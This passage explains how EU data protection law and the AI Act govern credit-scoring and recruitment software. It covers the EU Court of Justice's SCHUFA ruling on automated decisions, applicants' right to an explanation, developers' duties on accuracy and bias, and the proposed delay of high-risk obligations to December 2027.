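Data protection law gives Europeans a way to challenge a score without proving discrimination. A bank refused a German applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA's position resembled Workday's, since it calculated the score but the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. EU law allows such decisions only in certain cases, and normally with a right to contest the result and have a person review it.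 In a 2025 case about another credit agency, the Court added that applicants are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how the agency used their data.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with validity. It classes recruitment and credit-scoring software as high-risk, along with some tools for police and courts. Developers must make these systems appropriately accurate, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose when strictly necessary, which could help them avoid the problem American lenders have outside the mortgage market. Banks must also assess a credit model's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Discrimination law still determines when someone may act on an accurate but unequal prediction, because the Act does not.

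Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed December 2, 2027 as the new date for uses such as hiring and credit.
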